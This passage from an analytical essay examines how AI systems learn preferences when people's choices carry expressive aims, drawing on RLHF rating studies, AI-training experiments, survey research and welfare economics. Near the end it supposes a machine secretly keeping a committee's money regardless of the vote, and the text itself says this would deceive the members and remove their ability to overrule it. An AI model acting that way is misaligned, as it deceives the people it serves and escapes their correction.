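With only a handful of votes per person, a learner could fit the additional terms $D$, $e$ and $m$ to noise. This risk is manageable because three terms are few compared with the thousands of features by which ordinary options can differ, and priors keep estimates moderate until there is enough evidence. *From Weights to Words* (2026) found that describing choices by a small number of interpretable dimensions improved preference learning in two preregistered experiments, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, with about 450 participants each.

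More worryingly, a learner could use $e$ to explain away choices that its designer doesn't like. Suppose Greta wants the donations ($D = 2$) and has no expressive aim. When she decides alone, she votes yes 88 per cent of the time. Her machine's designer is convinced that nobody wants to give money away, so he gives $D$ a prior centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and $e$ a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2. After observing many of her decisions, the machine estimates $D$ at −1.99 and $e$ at 3.99. It will keep the money and attribute her consistent support for the charity to a taste for saying yes.

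The best protection is to test the learner's predictions at a value of $p$ it hasn't yet seen. At $p = 0.1$, this learner predicts that Greta will vote yes 98 per cent of the time, but she does so only 55 per cent of the time. In twenty votes she will vote no about nine times on average, while the learner predicts fewer than one. Votes at low $p$ couldn't distinguish Ana from Felix, but they quickly reveal the error of a learner that attributes everything to act value.

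The same test can show that an expressive term is needed. Suppose two learners have each seen 100 of Ana's votes at $p = 0.1$ and 100 at $p = 1$. The learner that assumes $e = 0$ settles on $D = -0.89$ as a compromise between the two settings, and predicts that she'll vote yes 44 per cent of the time at $p = 0.25$. The learner with both terms predicts 62 per cent, which is her true rate. Another 100 votes at $p = 0.25$ would usually be enough to tell which is right. A learner with a separate act value for every setting would also fit all the old votes, but it would make no prediction at $p = 0.25$ for new votes to test.

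Testing the learner on votes held back at random isn't enough, because it has already seen the conditions under which people cast them. Murthy and colleagues tested their model on held-back answers, and its average error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at random. But those answers came from the same combinations of models, goals and instructions as the answers they had fitted. In Greta's case, a learner that attributed Felix's motives to Ana would pass such a test perfectly at $p = 0.1$.

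If the conditions vary enough, a learner may not need the true reward function to predict behaviour well. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that a reward learned from sufficiently different environments will transfer to a new environment, even if the reward isn't fully identified.

A learner that predicts Greta's votes correctly may still act wrongly on her behalf when she doesn't vote. If her act value changes steadily with $p$, the learner will count the change as outcome gain, and its predictions will still be right at every $p$. It could therefore pass every held-out test and be wrong about whether she wants the donation. Detecting this error would require a different kind of evidence, such as how she reacts when somebody else makes the donation.

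## Choices people make for AI systems to learn from

Greta's machine learns from a few people whose votes move real money, but most AI systems learn from much larger groups whose choices have little effect. The developer of a chatbot, for example, might pay raters to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and then fit one reward model to all of them. A rater who picks answer A over answer B doesn't receive A. Her click barely changes the finished model, and either choice takes the same effort.

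Under the formula $pD + e + m$, expressive aims should weigh most in these conditions. Suppose each comparison contributes a 100,000th of the difference between a cautious chatbot and a blunt one, so that $p$ is 0.00001. A rater would much rather use the blunt one (an outcome gain of 100) but thinks caution is the right thing to endorse (an act value of 0.5). Her wish for a blunt chatbot contributes 0.001 to the log-odds, so she picks the cautious answer 62 per cent of the time, and a reward model fitted to her choices would score caution higher.

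This inference from the formula could be wrong about real raters. A rater may care about everyone who will use the model. If a million people each gain 0.1 from the blunt version and she values their gains like her own, then $D$ is 100,000 and $pD$ is 1, which exceeds her act value. She may also follow the company's guidelines just to keep her job. That aim concerns an outcome, but not what the model becomes, and a learner could easily mistake it for an expressive aim. Direct evidence requires experiments in which people know that an AI system will learn from their choices.

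### Turning down money to train an AI

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reports two such experiments with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. Participants were always the second player. They saw 24 offers between $1 and $6, half of them supposedly from other people and half from an AI, and received 5 per cent of what they earned in one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average.

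In the first experiment, about half of the 213 participants learned that their choices would train an AI they'd face in a later session. These participants rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did. They may have done so to get better offers for themselves later, especially since the later session would pay a 15 per cent bonus. So the second experiment added a group who knew that only other people would face the AI. This group also rejected more low offers than the control group, and Treiman and colleagues found no significant difference between those training the AI for themselves and those training it for others.

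These participants may have been teaching the AI a norm. That would be aiming at an outcome, because an AI that learns that people reject low offers will make better ones, and somebody will benefit. Even when strangers benefit, the aim may not be entirely selfless, because participants may have hoped that others were doing the same for them, as Treiman and colleagues note.

They may also have been taking a stand. Someone could feel that she shouldn't accept an insulting offer while a machine is learning from her, whatever the machine does later. They may also have wanted to look good. The training groups, but not the control group, saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder that an AI was learning from them. Participants were online and saw only outlines of their partners, but the picture could still have made someone feel watched.

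Comparing the two training groups can't separate these motives, because a generous teacher, a person taking a stand and a person who feels watched would all behave much the same in both. An experimenter could remove the webcam to see how much of the effect depends on it. She could also vary how much the AI learns from each participant, which should matter to a teacher but not to someone with a fixed act value. If people still rejected more offers when they knew the AI's designers would delete their data, teaching couldn't be the reason.

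Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments with the same basic result. They also invited participants back to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their choices. The people who had trained an AI before kept up their new behaviour, which the paper attributes to habit. A developer who used the second session to measure their ordinary preferences would therefore still get a distorted answer. The participants may still have changed their behaviour originally to teach the AI, then continued out of habit when that reason no longer applied.

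In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool had the AI learn to respond to offers instead of making them. A participant who would later make offers to this AI had a selfish reason to accept everything, because she would get the money now and teach the AI to accept whatever she offered later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, so they were probably not calculating how to earn more, and the paper suggests that they relied on intuition. They might still have wanted to teach the AI to refuse bad deals. A desire to take a stand against unfair offers would also explain why people reject them whether the AI is learning to make offers or to answer them.

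### Literal and teaching demonstrators

Robotics researchers had already considered what a machine should do if people might be teaching it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan compared a *literal* demonstrator, who just does the task well, with a *pedagogic* one, who chooses actions that will help the robot work out what she wants. Someone crossing a floor of coloured tiles, some of them dangerous, would normally take the shortest safe path. If she wanted to show a robot which colours were safe, she might take a detour to step on more of the safe colours.

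A robot that assumes a person is trying to teach it can learn more from a detour she takes across a tiled floor. But if she was just crossing the floor, the robot may infer preferences from tiles she missed by chance. Milli and Dragan asked whether it is safer to assume that the person is teaching or that she isn't when the robot can't tell.

Suppose the person and the robot share a payoff $U$, which depends on how she acts and how the robot interprets her. Let $h_0$ be a literal person and $r_0$ the robot that does best with her. Let $h_1$ be a person who teaches in the way that works best with $r_0$, and $r_1$ the robot that does best with *her*. Then

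$$U(h_0,r_1) \le U(h_0,r_0) \le U(h_1,r_0) \le U(h_1,r_1)$$

The first inequality holds because $r_0$ is the best robot for a literal person, the second because $h_1$ is the best person for $r_0$, and the third because $r_1$ is the best robot for $h_1$. So the literal robot does at least as well as expected if the person turns out to be teaching. If she isn't teaching, the robot that expects teaching may do worse than the literal robot would with either kind of person. Milli and Dragan's tests on human demonstrations also favoured the literal interpretation.

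The proof depends on the person and the robot wanting the same thing. Ana, who votes for donations she doesn't want, is neither doing the task well nor trying to help a learner, so the guarantee doesn't cover her. It applies better to the ultimatum game if participants were teaching the AI. An AI that took their rejections literally would make higher offers, as they intended, but it would be wrong about which offers they'd accept when no AI was learning from them.

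### One trainer or a hundred

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval varied how much an algorithm learned from each person, which is close to varying $p$. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2022), they had students choose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with a partner. One choice, drawn at random, determined what the pair were paid. A standard machine-learning algorithm then used the choices as training data and made a 31st choice by itself, which was worth as much as the first payment. These are the results for decisions in which one option was better for the student and the other for the partner:

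| Who trained the algorithm | Whom it decided for | Selfish choices |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | The student's own pair | 66% |
| The student alone | Another pair | 69% |
| The student and one other, equally | Both their pairs | 80% |
| The student and 99 others | The student's own pair | 80% |

Unlike Chen and Schonger's donors, who gave more when their choices were less likely to take effect, these students gave less when they had less influence. The simple formula has trouble explaining this drop. When the algorithm decides for the student's own pair, the trade-off is of the same kind as hers, so if she cared only about the results, she should choose as before. Noise would bring her choices closer to an even split, so it could explain the rise from 66 to 80 per cent only if generous students became careless and selfish ones didn't. A fixed act value for generosity would make her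 more generous when she had less influence.

Klockmann and colleagues conclude that students felt less responsible when others trained the algorithm too, and used this as an excuse. If so, part of the value of acting generously shrinks along with a person's influence, as Hanson and Cowen suspected it would for voters.

An observer who applied Ana's method to the first and last rows would wrongly conclude that students wanted the algorithm to be generous. The log-odds of a generous choice are −0.66 with full influence and −1.40 with 1 per cent, so he would estimate an outcome gain of about 0.75. But if students had wanted this, they should have been more generous when the algorithm decided for another pair, because its generosity would then have cost them nothing, but they weren't. He would also predict 74 per cent selfish choices with half the influence, compared with the 80 per cent observed.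 Perhaps whether students share responsibility matters more than how much of it they keep.

With only 29 to 34 deciders per group, these comparisons are rough, although the two increases from 66 to 80 per cent are significant at the 2 per cent level. The published version, *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (2025), also attributes the change to diluted responsibility and not to incentives. In a companion experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, people who knew they were training an AI that would affect future participants chose differently only if the consequences could also fall on them. This fits badly with the ultimatum-game result, where people training an AI for strangers gave up as much as those training it for themselves.

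A commercial rater has no more influence than the students who shared the training with 99 others. But she isn't dividing money with anyone, so diluted responsibility can't give her an excuse to keep more for herself. She may instead be tempted to skim the answers, in which case low influence could make her ratings noisier without making them more expressive.

### Ratings that contradict each other

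Raters sometimes contradict themselves. The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases where the same person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. It used two datasets with scores from 0 to 100 and counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, 20 per cent of pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36 per cent were.

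One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such ratings don't reflect a settled preference. People may have no view, or they may make one up on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

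These contradictions don't cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Such reversals are most likely with the small groups of raters typical of RLHF. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

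The consistent raters may not be the better judges. Someone who gives every alarming prompt 100 will never contradict herself, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can drift up or down. This difference in how people use the scale could explain part of the 13-point gap.

Inconsistency is also a poor sign of expressive aims. Suppose a rater marks every question about reactors as extremely harmful because she thinks any decent person would condemn it, although she'd be happy for a chatbot to answer most of them. Her scores will be consistent across days and wordings. If developers keep only consistent raters, they will keep her, and expressive ratings may make up a larger share of the remaining data.

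Inconsistent scores could still be expressive. A request that mentions "ignoring alarms" sounds more wicked than one about "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms", so someone who wants to condemn wickedness might score the first much higher. She could judge both equally dangerous, but condemning the first would have a higher act value for her.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into those that reflect no preference, those that reflect a preference constructed on the spot, those distorted by the measurement, and those that reflect a genuine preference. They have no category for expression. They acknowledge that their tests can't detect a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative". For the same reason, the tests would also miss a rater who always reads "Which answer is better?" as "Which answer should I be seen to support?" One of their criteria for a genuine preference is that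 it predicts what people actually choose. Applying that criterion could expose expression if the choice had real consequences for the rater, but the paper's tests compare ratings only with other ratings.

### Asking raters to judge differently

Developers can also try to change how raters answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to make people's comparisons match the assumptions of the algorithm that learns from them.

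Participants compared short clips of a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose it picks up a coin while driving away from the goal in the first clip, and drives straight towards the goal without reaching it in the second. People who add up the points in each clip would prefer the first, while people who judge how far the driving falls short of the best possible would prefer the second. An algorithm that makes the wrong assumption about how people compare clips can infer the wrong rewards, even from careful raters.

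Showing participants the relevant totals brought their answers close to either model. This shows that people can follow the models, but it isn't useful in practice because a developer who could compute the totals would already know the rewards. Training people to judge in a particular way also worked in the original task, but in a new task it failed for one of the models, perhaps because applying it was tiring. Changing only the wording of the question helped for some models in some settings.

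None of these models includes an expressive aim, and few people would feel that they express much about themselves by preferring a clip of a vehicle. The experiments therefore don't show that training or rewording would stop a rater from taking a stand. They do suggest that a developer could try asking some raters which answer they would want to receive and others which answer a chatbot ought to give. A difference between the groups would show that the wording matters, but it wouldn't prove that the first group was reporting $D$, since answering that question has an act value too. It would be better to give raters' choices consequences, for instance by letting each rater use the version of the chatbot that her own ratings favour.

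### What partisans say in surveys

Political scientists have studied a similar problem for longer. American surveys often find that Democrats and Republicans disagree about plain facts. Republicans, for example, are more likely to say that the budget deficit rose under Bill Clinton. They may believe it, or they may be saying it to criticise a Democrat. Respondents lose nothing by giving either answer, and their answers change almost nothing, much like a rater's click.

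John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber (2015) paid some respondents for correct answers. This cut the gap between the parties' answers by more than half, and paying a smaller sum for "don't know" cut it further. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna (2015) also found that payment made answers about the economy less partisan.

Payment gives the respondent a personal outcome aim that can compete with her wish to support her party. Suppose the party's answer has an act value of 1 to her, she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it's wrong, and there are only two answers. If a correct answer earns her $b$, measured in the same units, her log-odds of giving the party's answer are

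$$1 + b(0.2 - 0.8) = 1 - 0.6b$$

She is more likely to give the other answer once $b$ exceeds about 1.7. But if she has no idea which answer is right, her expected payment is the same for either one, so she loses no money by cheering for her party. The gap that remains when people are paid therefore isn't necessarily sincere belief. If a question has several possible answers, a payment for "don't know" can give her a reason to stop guessing in her party's favour. Payments can also mislead in the other direction, if people give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct while privately believing something else.

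Shortly after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks (2018) showed people photographs of the crowds at his inauguration and at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which had more people in it. The Obama crowd was plainly larger. Fifteen per cent of Trump voters picked the other photograph, compared with 2 per cent of Clinton voters and 3 per cent of non-voters. False beliefs can't easily explain this difference, since people only had to look at the photographs. But the size of the crowd was a heated political topic that week, so people who wanted to show support for Trump were unusually tempted to pick the wrong one.

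Later studies found less expressive answering on other questions. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) found that much of the gap between partisans' answers remained when participants were paid for correct answers, and that partisans tended to look for information in sources that suited them. Matthew Graham and Omer Yair (2024) used several methods to test whether Republicans who said that Joe Biden had stolen the 2020 election really believed it. They found little sign that these Republicans were merely expressing support for Trump.

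A developer therefore can't apply one correction from these studies to every rating. The expressive part may be large when someone compares two crowds and small when she reports a belief that matters to her. It could also vary when raters compare jokes about a politician, recipes or answers about abortion, and developers would need experiments on each kind of question to find out.

One of the survey methods might help here. Yair and Huber (2020) studied why people rate potential partners from the other party as less attractive. When respondents could also say what they thought of the person's values, the partisan difference in attractiveness ratings shrank. Similarly, a rater who could press a separate button to disapprove of an answer might be more willing to admit that it was useful.

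### Likes, rentals and private viewing

Online platforms collect choices from people who never agreed to rate anything. Other people may see a person's likes but usually can't see her searches or what she views, so comparing the two seems to offer a way to measure $m$.

*Everybody Lies* (2017), by the economist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, compares *The Atlantic*, a serious magazine, with the *National Enquirer*, a gossip tabloid. The two had similar circulations and similar numbers of Google searches, but *The Atlantic* was about 27 times as popular on Facebook. People probably don't mind their friends knowing they read *The Atlantic*. But the two magazines may also have different readers, and those who buy a tabloid at the supermarket may be less likely to follow any magazine online. To measure how much image affects what people choose, an observer would have to compare the same people's public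 and private choices.

Film rentals let researchers compare choices made by the same person. Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman (2009) studied customers of an online DVD service, who ordered films in advance and kept them until they had time to watch. Customers kept films they felt they *should* watch, such as documentaries, for longer than films they *wanted* to watch, such as action films. A system that learned only from their orders would overestimate how soon they'd watch a documentary.

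Someone might order documentaries because she likes to think of herself as a person who watches them. Or she might expect to be in the mood for one next week and then be too tired. The difference between the two kinds of film shrank as customers gained experience with the service, which is more consistent with people learning to predict their own moods than with a steady pleasure in ordering serious films. Delay alone can't show which explanation is right, because a person can want to have seen a film and still put off watching it.

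In June 2024 the social network X stopped showing users which posts other people had liked. The author of a post could still see who liked it, so likes had a smaller audience but not a fully private one. X's owner, Elon Musk, soon announced a large increase in likes. People may have felt freer to like posts they would have been embarrassed to be seen liking, but publicity about the change could also have increased the total.

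Knowing which posts gained likes would be more informative. If social image had been holding people back, the same users should have started to like more of the posts they'd have been embarrassed to be seen liking, with little change for recipes and pictures of dogs. They should also have stopped liking some posts they had endorsed only for show. These effects could leave total likes unchanged, even if many likes had been partly for an audience. Accounts that never revealed their owners' names would make a useful comparison group, since their owners had less reputation to protect.

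## Which aims an AI system should serve when it acts for someone

Suppose the machine has correctly inferred that Ana's outcome gain from a donation is −2 and that voting for one has an act value of 1 for her. It now runs the committee's accounts, and a charity has asked for money, but nobody will vote on the request. The machine still has to decide whether to count Ana's act value when she isn't the one acting.

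### The argument for serving outcomes alone

A short argument leads to the answer that it shouldn't:

1. Ana wants the outcome for itself, so it is worth the same to her whoever brings it about.
2. The act value of a yes comes from her casting the vote herself.
3. If the machine sends or keeps the money, that is the machine's act, and it expresses nothing about her.
4. So once she has handed over the decision, her act value is lost whatever the machine does.
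5. The machine should therefore act on $D$ alone and keep the money.

For some activities this is clearly right. Someone who enjoys running gains nothing if a robot runs round the park for her.

To see what depends on the argument, let $\lambda$ be the share of the act value that survives when the machine acts in Ana's place. Compared with keeping the money, sending it is then worth

$$D + \lambda e$$

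to her. The argument assumes that $\lambda$ is 0, which makes a donation worth −2 to Ana. Even if $\lambda$ were 1, it would be worth −1, so the machine should keep the money in either case. The dispute matters for her colleague Ida, who has the same $D = -2$ but an act value of 3. If the machine served only Ida, it should send the money when $\lambda$ is above two thirds and keep it otherwise.

### Giving, voting, consoling and boycotting

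Ida could tell the machine to give the charity a fixed sum every month. Authorising the payments could have the full act value of 3, even though the machine would make them. A machine that served only outcomes would then have a reason to cancel the payments, because she would already have the act value and the payments would only cost her money. But she wanted to give, and she hasn't given anything if the money never leaves her account. When authorising the machine is itself the expressive act, the machine has to do what she authorised.

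People can already vote through others, as in Britain, where a voter can appoint a proxy. Hillman thinks that members of a household do something similar informally. He cites a 1994 study by Guttman, Hilger and Shachmurove, who found that people who lived with more eligible adults were less likely to vote, and he suggests that one member can express the identity of the others. If so, $\lambda$ is above zero even for voting. But the evidence is weak, because larger households may contain more young adults, who vote less. In a national election $pD$ is close to zero, so a machine that cast someone's vote on $D$ alone would ignore nearly all of her reason for voting.

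A condolence note counts against the claim that an outcome is worth the same whoever brings it about. A woman's friend has lost his father, and she wants to comfort him. A machine could write a better note than she could, but he would be comforted partly because she had written it herself. If he knows that a machine wrote it, much of the comfort is lost, and if he doesn't, she has deceived him. The machine could still help by reminding her to write or finding his address.

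Convention determines how much of the note she has to write herself. A stranger wrote the verse in a printed sympathy card, yet people accept that sending the card expresses sympathy. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people can value something in a particular way only where others uphold norms for doing so. This is plausible for condolences, though it may be too strong as a general claim, since someone can cherish a thing that nobody around them understands. If the conventions for condolences change, $\lambda$ will change too.

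The man who boycotts a clothing company might let an AI system buy his clothes. The company's shirts are cheap and fit him well, and one customer makes no difference to how it treats its workers. If the system considered only outcomes, it would buy him one of those shirts. He could fairly complain that it had made him a customer, with his own money and in his own name. A vegetarian could make the same complaint if her cook put beef stock in her soup. An agent can evidently break someone's commitment for him, even if it can't give him the full value of keeping it. If the system avoids the company's shirts without telling him, his boycott remains intact, though he may never feel that he has refused anything.

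In *Expressive Theories of Law*, Anderson and Pildes (2000) develop an account of collective agency on which groups such as states can be responsible for what their actions express. States act through officials, so on this account an act can express something about an agent that didn't physically perform it. By analogy, a machine's act on Ida's authority could express something about her. But officials act under rules that make clear whom they represent, and a machine might act in ways Ida never foresaw.

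### Commitments that matter more than results

In a 1973 example, the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who can get a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously. Judged by its results, accepting looks better for his family and perhaps for the world. George may still care more about refusing than about anything else in the decision. A machine that applied for the job on his behalf because it considered only the results would be substituting its designer's values for his.

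The economist Amartya Sen drew a related distinction in *Rational Fools* (1977). He called your concern about torture *sympathy* if hearing about it makes you miserable, and *commitment* if it leaves you no worse off but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Sen's commitment differs from act value, because someone committed to ending torture wants an outcome. But a person can also be committed to taking no part in something, whether or not it happens anyway, as George is when he refuses.

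Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) gives an example that helps the argument for delegation. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host put her in the most comfortable chair, but she won't rush to take it herself. Her preferences depend on who does the choosing. If the machine acts like the host, it can give her the chair without embarrassing her. But if the machine is hers, and everyone sees it reserve the chair before the other guests arrive, she has as much reason to be embarrassed as if she had rushed to take it herself.

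Ana might likewise be glad if the machine kept the money, as long as she didn't have to say so. This would serve her outcome aim, but it could also remove a restraint she would endorse on reflection. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) found that people cheated more for money when they could delegate the reporting of a die roll to a machine, especially if they could give it a vague goal instead of telling it to lie. Much of their honesty was limited to acts they performed themselves, and a machine that discards act values would exploit that limit.

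Anderson's theory of value gives a deeper reason for taking expressive aims seriously. In her view, people primarily value persons and things, through attitudes such as love, respect and admiration, and it is rational to act in ways that adequately express those attitudes. Outcomes matter because the people and things they affect matter. If Ida respects the charity's clients, that respect is the source of both her wish for them to be better off and her wish to stand up for them. A machine that served only the first wish would ignore part of what her respect leads her to want.

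However, the theory doesn't automatically support Ana's yes vote. She votes for the donation while hoping it fails, and Anderson could reasonably ask whether that adequately expresses concern for the charity's clients. Ana would seem to show more concern by giving them a smaller sum she was willing to part with. Taking expressive values seriously can therefore include telling someone that a gesture is empty.

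In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences aren't basic. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates her options by several separate standards, weighs the results against each other as far as she can, and then decides. A machine given only Ana's total of −1 couldn't tell how she would feel about a donation she had no part in. If it were given her standards, it could check which of them still applied when it acted without her.

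Sometimes a person can't weigh her standards against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. It's possible that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good either. George may have the same difficulty comparing his family's income with his opposition to weapons. If so, no value of $\lambda$ would help, because the formula assumes he has an exchange rate between the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would help such a person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best.

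*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists several ways to separate preferences that count from those that don't, and points out that each relies on a normative concept from outside the theory of preference. Some welfare economists, for example, ignore choices made under conditions such as addiction, while others "launder" preferences to remove biases. Serving only $D$ is also a form of laundering, and nothing in the data on Ana's votes justifies it. Adding $e$ to $D$ at full weight needs a justification too, because it assumes that standing up for a charity through a machine is as good as doing so in person.

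A machine can respect expressive aims without serving all of them. People vote to express contempt, for example, and they follow norms that harm them. But aims about outcomes can be just as bad, since some people want their neighbours to suffer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant might dissuade an angry user from acting against his better nature, and refuse to harm others. Neither response depends on whether the user's aim is expressive or about an outcome.

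Some expressive aims concern what a person is like over a lifetime. In a 2019 research agenda, Stuart Armstrong proposed that an AI system should distinguish a person's preferences about the world from her preferences about her own identity. Ida may want to *be* generous as well as to vote generously. If a machine does all her giving, even exactly as she would have done it, she may gradually lose the habit. Valuing each donation by its own $D$ and $e$ would leave out this loss.

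### Whether the good feeling is a benefit

Economists have had a similar dispute about what to count as a benefit of a public project. To value something that has no market price, such as a clean lake, they often ask people what they would pay for it. In 1992 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch published a survey of people in the Vancouver area. They asked one group what they would pay for a broad package of environmental services, and another what they would pay for rescue equipment and trained personnel, a small part of the package. On average, the second group offered nearly as much as the first.

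Kahneman and Knetsch also had other people rate how much moral satisfaction they would get from contributing to various causes. These ratings predicted fairly well which causes attracted larger offers. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that respondents were stating what they would pay for the moral satisfaction of contributing, rather than what the public good was worth to them. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) found something similar when they asked what people would pay to save birds from dying in oil ponds. People offered about $80 on average to save 2,000 birds, and only about $88 to save 200,000.

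Critics questioned both the evidence and the conclusion. V. Kerry Smith replied in 1992 that the verdict was premature. People can also have ordinary reasons to offer less for a package than for its parts separately, because their budgets are limited and one clean lake partly makes up for the loss of another. The bird results are harder to explain this way. The economist Michael Hanemann (1994) objected to judging people's motives at all. He noted that nobody proposed leaving out Catholics who ate fish on Fridays out of duty when economists estimated the demand for fish.

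Hanemann is right about fish, because Catholics who bought it both got the fish and fulfilled their duty. With a lake, people can get the good without the satisfaction of contributing to it. Suppose a million households would each pay $20 to clean a lake, of which $5 is for the clean lake and $15 is for the satisfaction of contributing. The work costs $12 million. If the government adds up these amounts, it finds $20 million of benefits and goes ahead. But if it pays for the work with a tax, and nobody feels virtuous about paying the tax, the households get a lake worth $5 million to them for $12 million. Whether the $15 is a real benefit depends on whether people still contribute in a way that gives them that satisfaction. The government faces the same question here as the machine does about $\lambda$.

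Voluntary gifts do give donors satisfaction, but economists still disagree about whether to count it. In Andreoni's model, this warm glow is part of the donor's utility, so anyone who adds up utilities will include it by default. Peter Diamond (2006), who studied how governments should tax or subsidise charitable giving, argued against including it in social welfare. The choice can change policy. For example, if a shelter needs $100, the money could come from five gifts of $20 or from a $20 tax on each of the same five people. If each giver would get $3 of warm glow, counting it makes the gifts look $15 better. A government that counted it would therefore have a reason to withhold public money from the shelter so that people could enjoy donating.

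That seems perverse, but partly because the shelter's residents bear the risk that the gifts won't come. A personal assistant has less reason to ignore its user's satisfaction. If she likes choosing a charity each December, and the charity does as well either way, automating her giving would take away something she enjoys for no gain.

Not all act value is satisfaction, however, and it would be odd to count a sense of duty as a benefit to the person who has it. Anderson (2001) observes in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of ‘preference’* that economists use a single concept of preference to explain behaviour, measure welfare and define rationality. Ana's $e$ was defined by its effect on her votes, so it helps explain her behaviour, but it may not measure her welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly distinguish *welfare preferences*, which concern only a person's own good, from *all-things-considered*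 preferences, which include her moral views. George's refusal may leave him worse off and still be what he wants, all things considered.

### Expressive-policy traps

Respecting each person's expressive aims can produce results that hardly anyone wants, like the unanimous vote for war in Caplan's example. Hillman calls these results *expressive-policy traps*.

A committee made up entirely of people like Ana shows how a trap develops. Suppose each member has $D = -2$ and $e = 1$, a donation passes by simple majority, and everyone correctly estimates the chance that her own vote will decide. That chance depends on how often the others vote yes, which depends in turn on their own chance of deciding. Solving for the rate at which everyone's behaviour is consistent gives:

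| Members | Each votes yes | Donation passes | Average result for each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | −0.27 |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | −0.50 |
| 5 | 57% | 63% | −0.69 |
| 101 | 73% | Almost always | −1.27 |

The last column includes the full act value of every yes vote. Everyone would get 0 if all of them voted no, so the members of the large committee are worse off even if we count expressive value, $e$, as a real benefit. If they all had Ida's act value of 3, unanimous yes votes would leave each of them at +1, and there would be no trap. The trap arises only when act value favours a policy but is too small to make up for the loss the policy causes.

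Experiments that Hillman reviews fit this condition loosely. Carter and Guerette (1992) had students vote between keeping $6 or $9 and sending $2 to charity. They found only weak evidence that students became more generous as their votes became less likely to decide the outcome. Some students voted for the charity even when their votes were likely to decide it. Fischer (1996) offered students the chance to keep $200, and with that much at stake, they did respond to how likely their votes were to decide the outcome, as the theory predicts. Traps should therefore be more common where policies cost voters a lot.

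It is much harder to identify a trap in real politics. Hillman argues that foreign aid doesn't help the poor and persists because it makes donors feel generous. But voters may believe that aid works or disagree with his reading of the evidence. They may also want poor people to have the money even at some cost to themselves, which would make $D$ positive. LKY School's *Between expressive behaviour and public policy*, a report of one of Hillman's lectures, gives unconditional welfare support as another example, and the same doubts apply. Anyone who calls a policy a trap needs an estimate of $D$ that doesn't come from their own opinion of the policy.

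A machine that knew everyone's $D$ could get Ana's committee out of its trap by keeping the money whatever the vote. The members could still vote, and in the committee of 101 each would get 0.73 on average from her yes votes and lose nothing. Hillman describes a political version of this, in which parties win the votes of expressive supporters by promising generous redistribution but carry out only a little of it once elected, so voters get the satisfaction of supporting it while paying little for it.

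If the committee members knew that their votes had no effect, $e$ could shrink towards zero, as Hanson and Cowen would expect. If they didn't know, the machine would be deceiving them and the charity. They could also no longer overrule the machine if it had misjudged $D$, and the machine couldn't tell a real change of heart from more expressive voting.

Hillman's other remedy is to tell people that they are being expressive, although he isn't confident it would work. According to the report of his lecture, traps would be less of a problem if people supported only policies they would be willing to implement. A machine could help without overruling anyone. Before the vote, it could privately tell each member what the donation would cost her and how often similar donations had passed, then ask whether she would still want it if the decision were hers. Her answer would also have an act value,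 but she would at least be thinking about the outcome.

The committee could also require only the members who vote yes to pay their shares. This would end the trap, because nobody could vote to spend the others' money. But people often have good reason to vote on joint spending, because each may be willing to pay only if everyone does, since her share alone would achieve little. Abolishing joint votes would protect people like Ana, but the group would lose projects that all the members really want.

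If a single AI system filled in a million ballots by the same rule, the choice of rule could decide an election, which one voter's ballot almost never does. Voting expressively for everyone could impose a policy that the system's users opposed, and voting on $D$ would give the designers' estimates of $D$ a great deal of political power. Both are strong reasons for people to fill in their own ballots.

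### Serving someone's image

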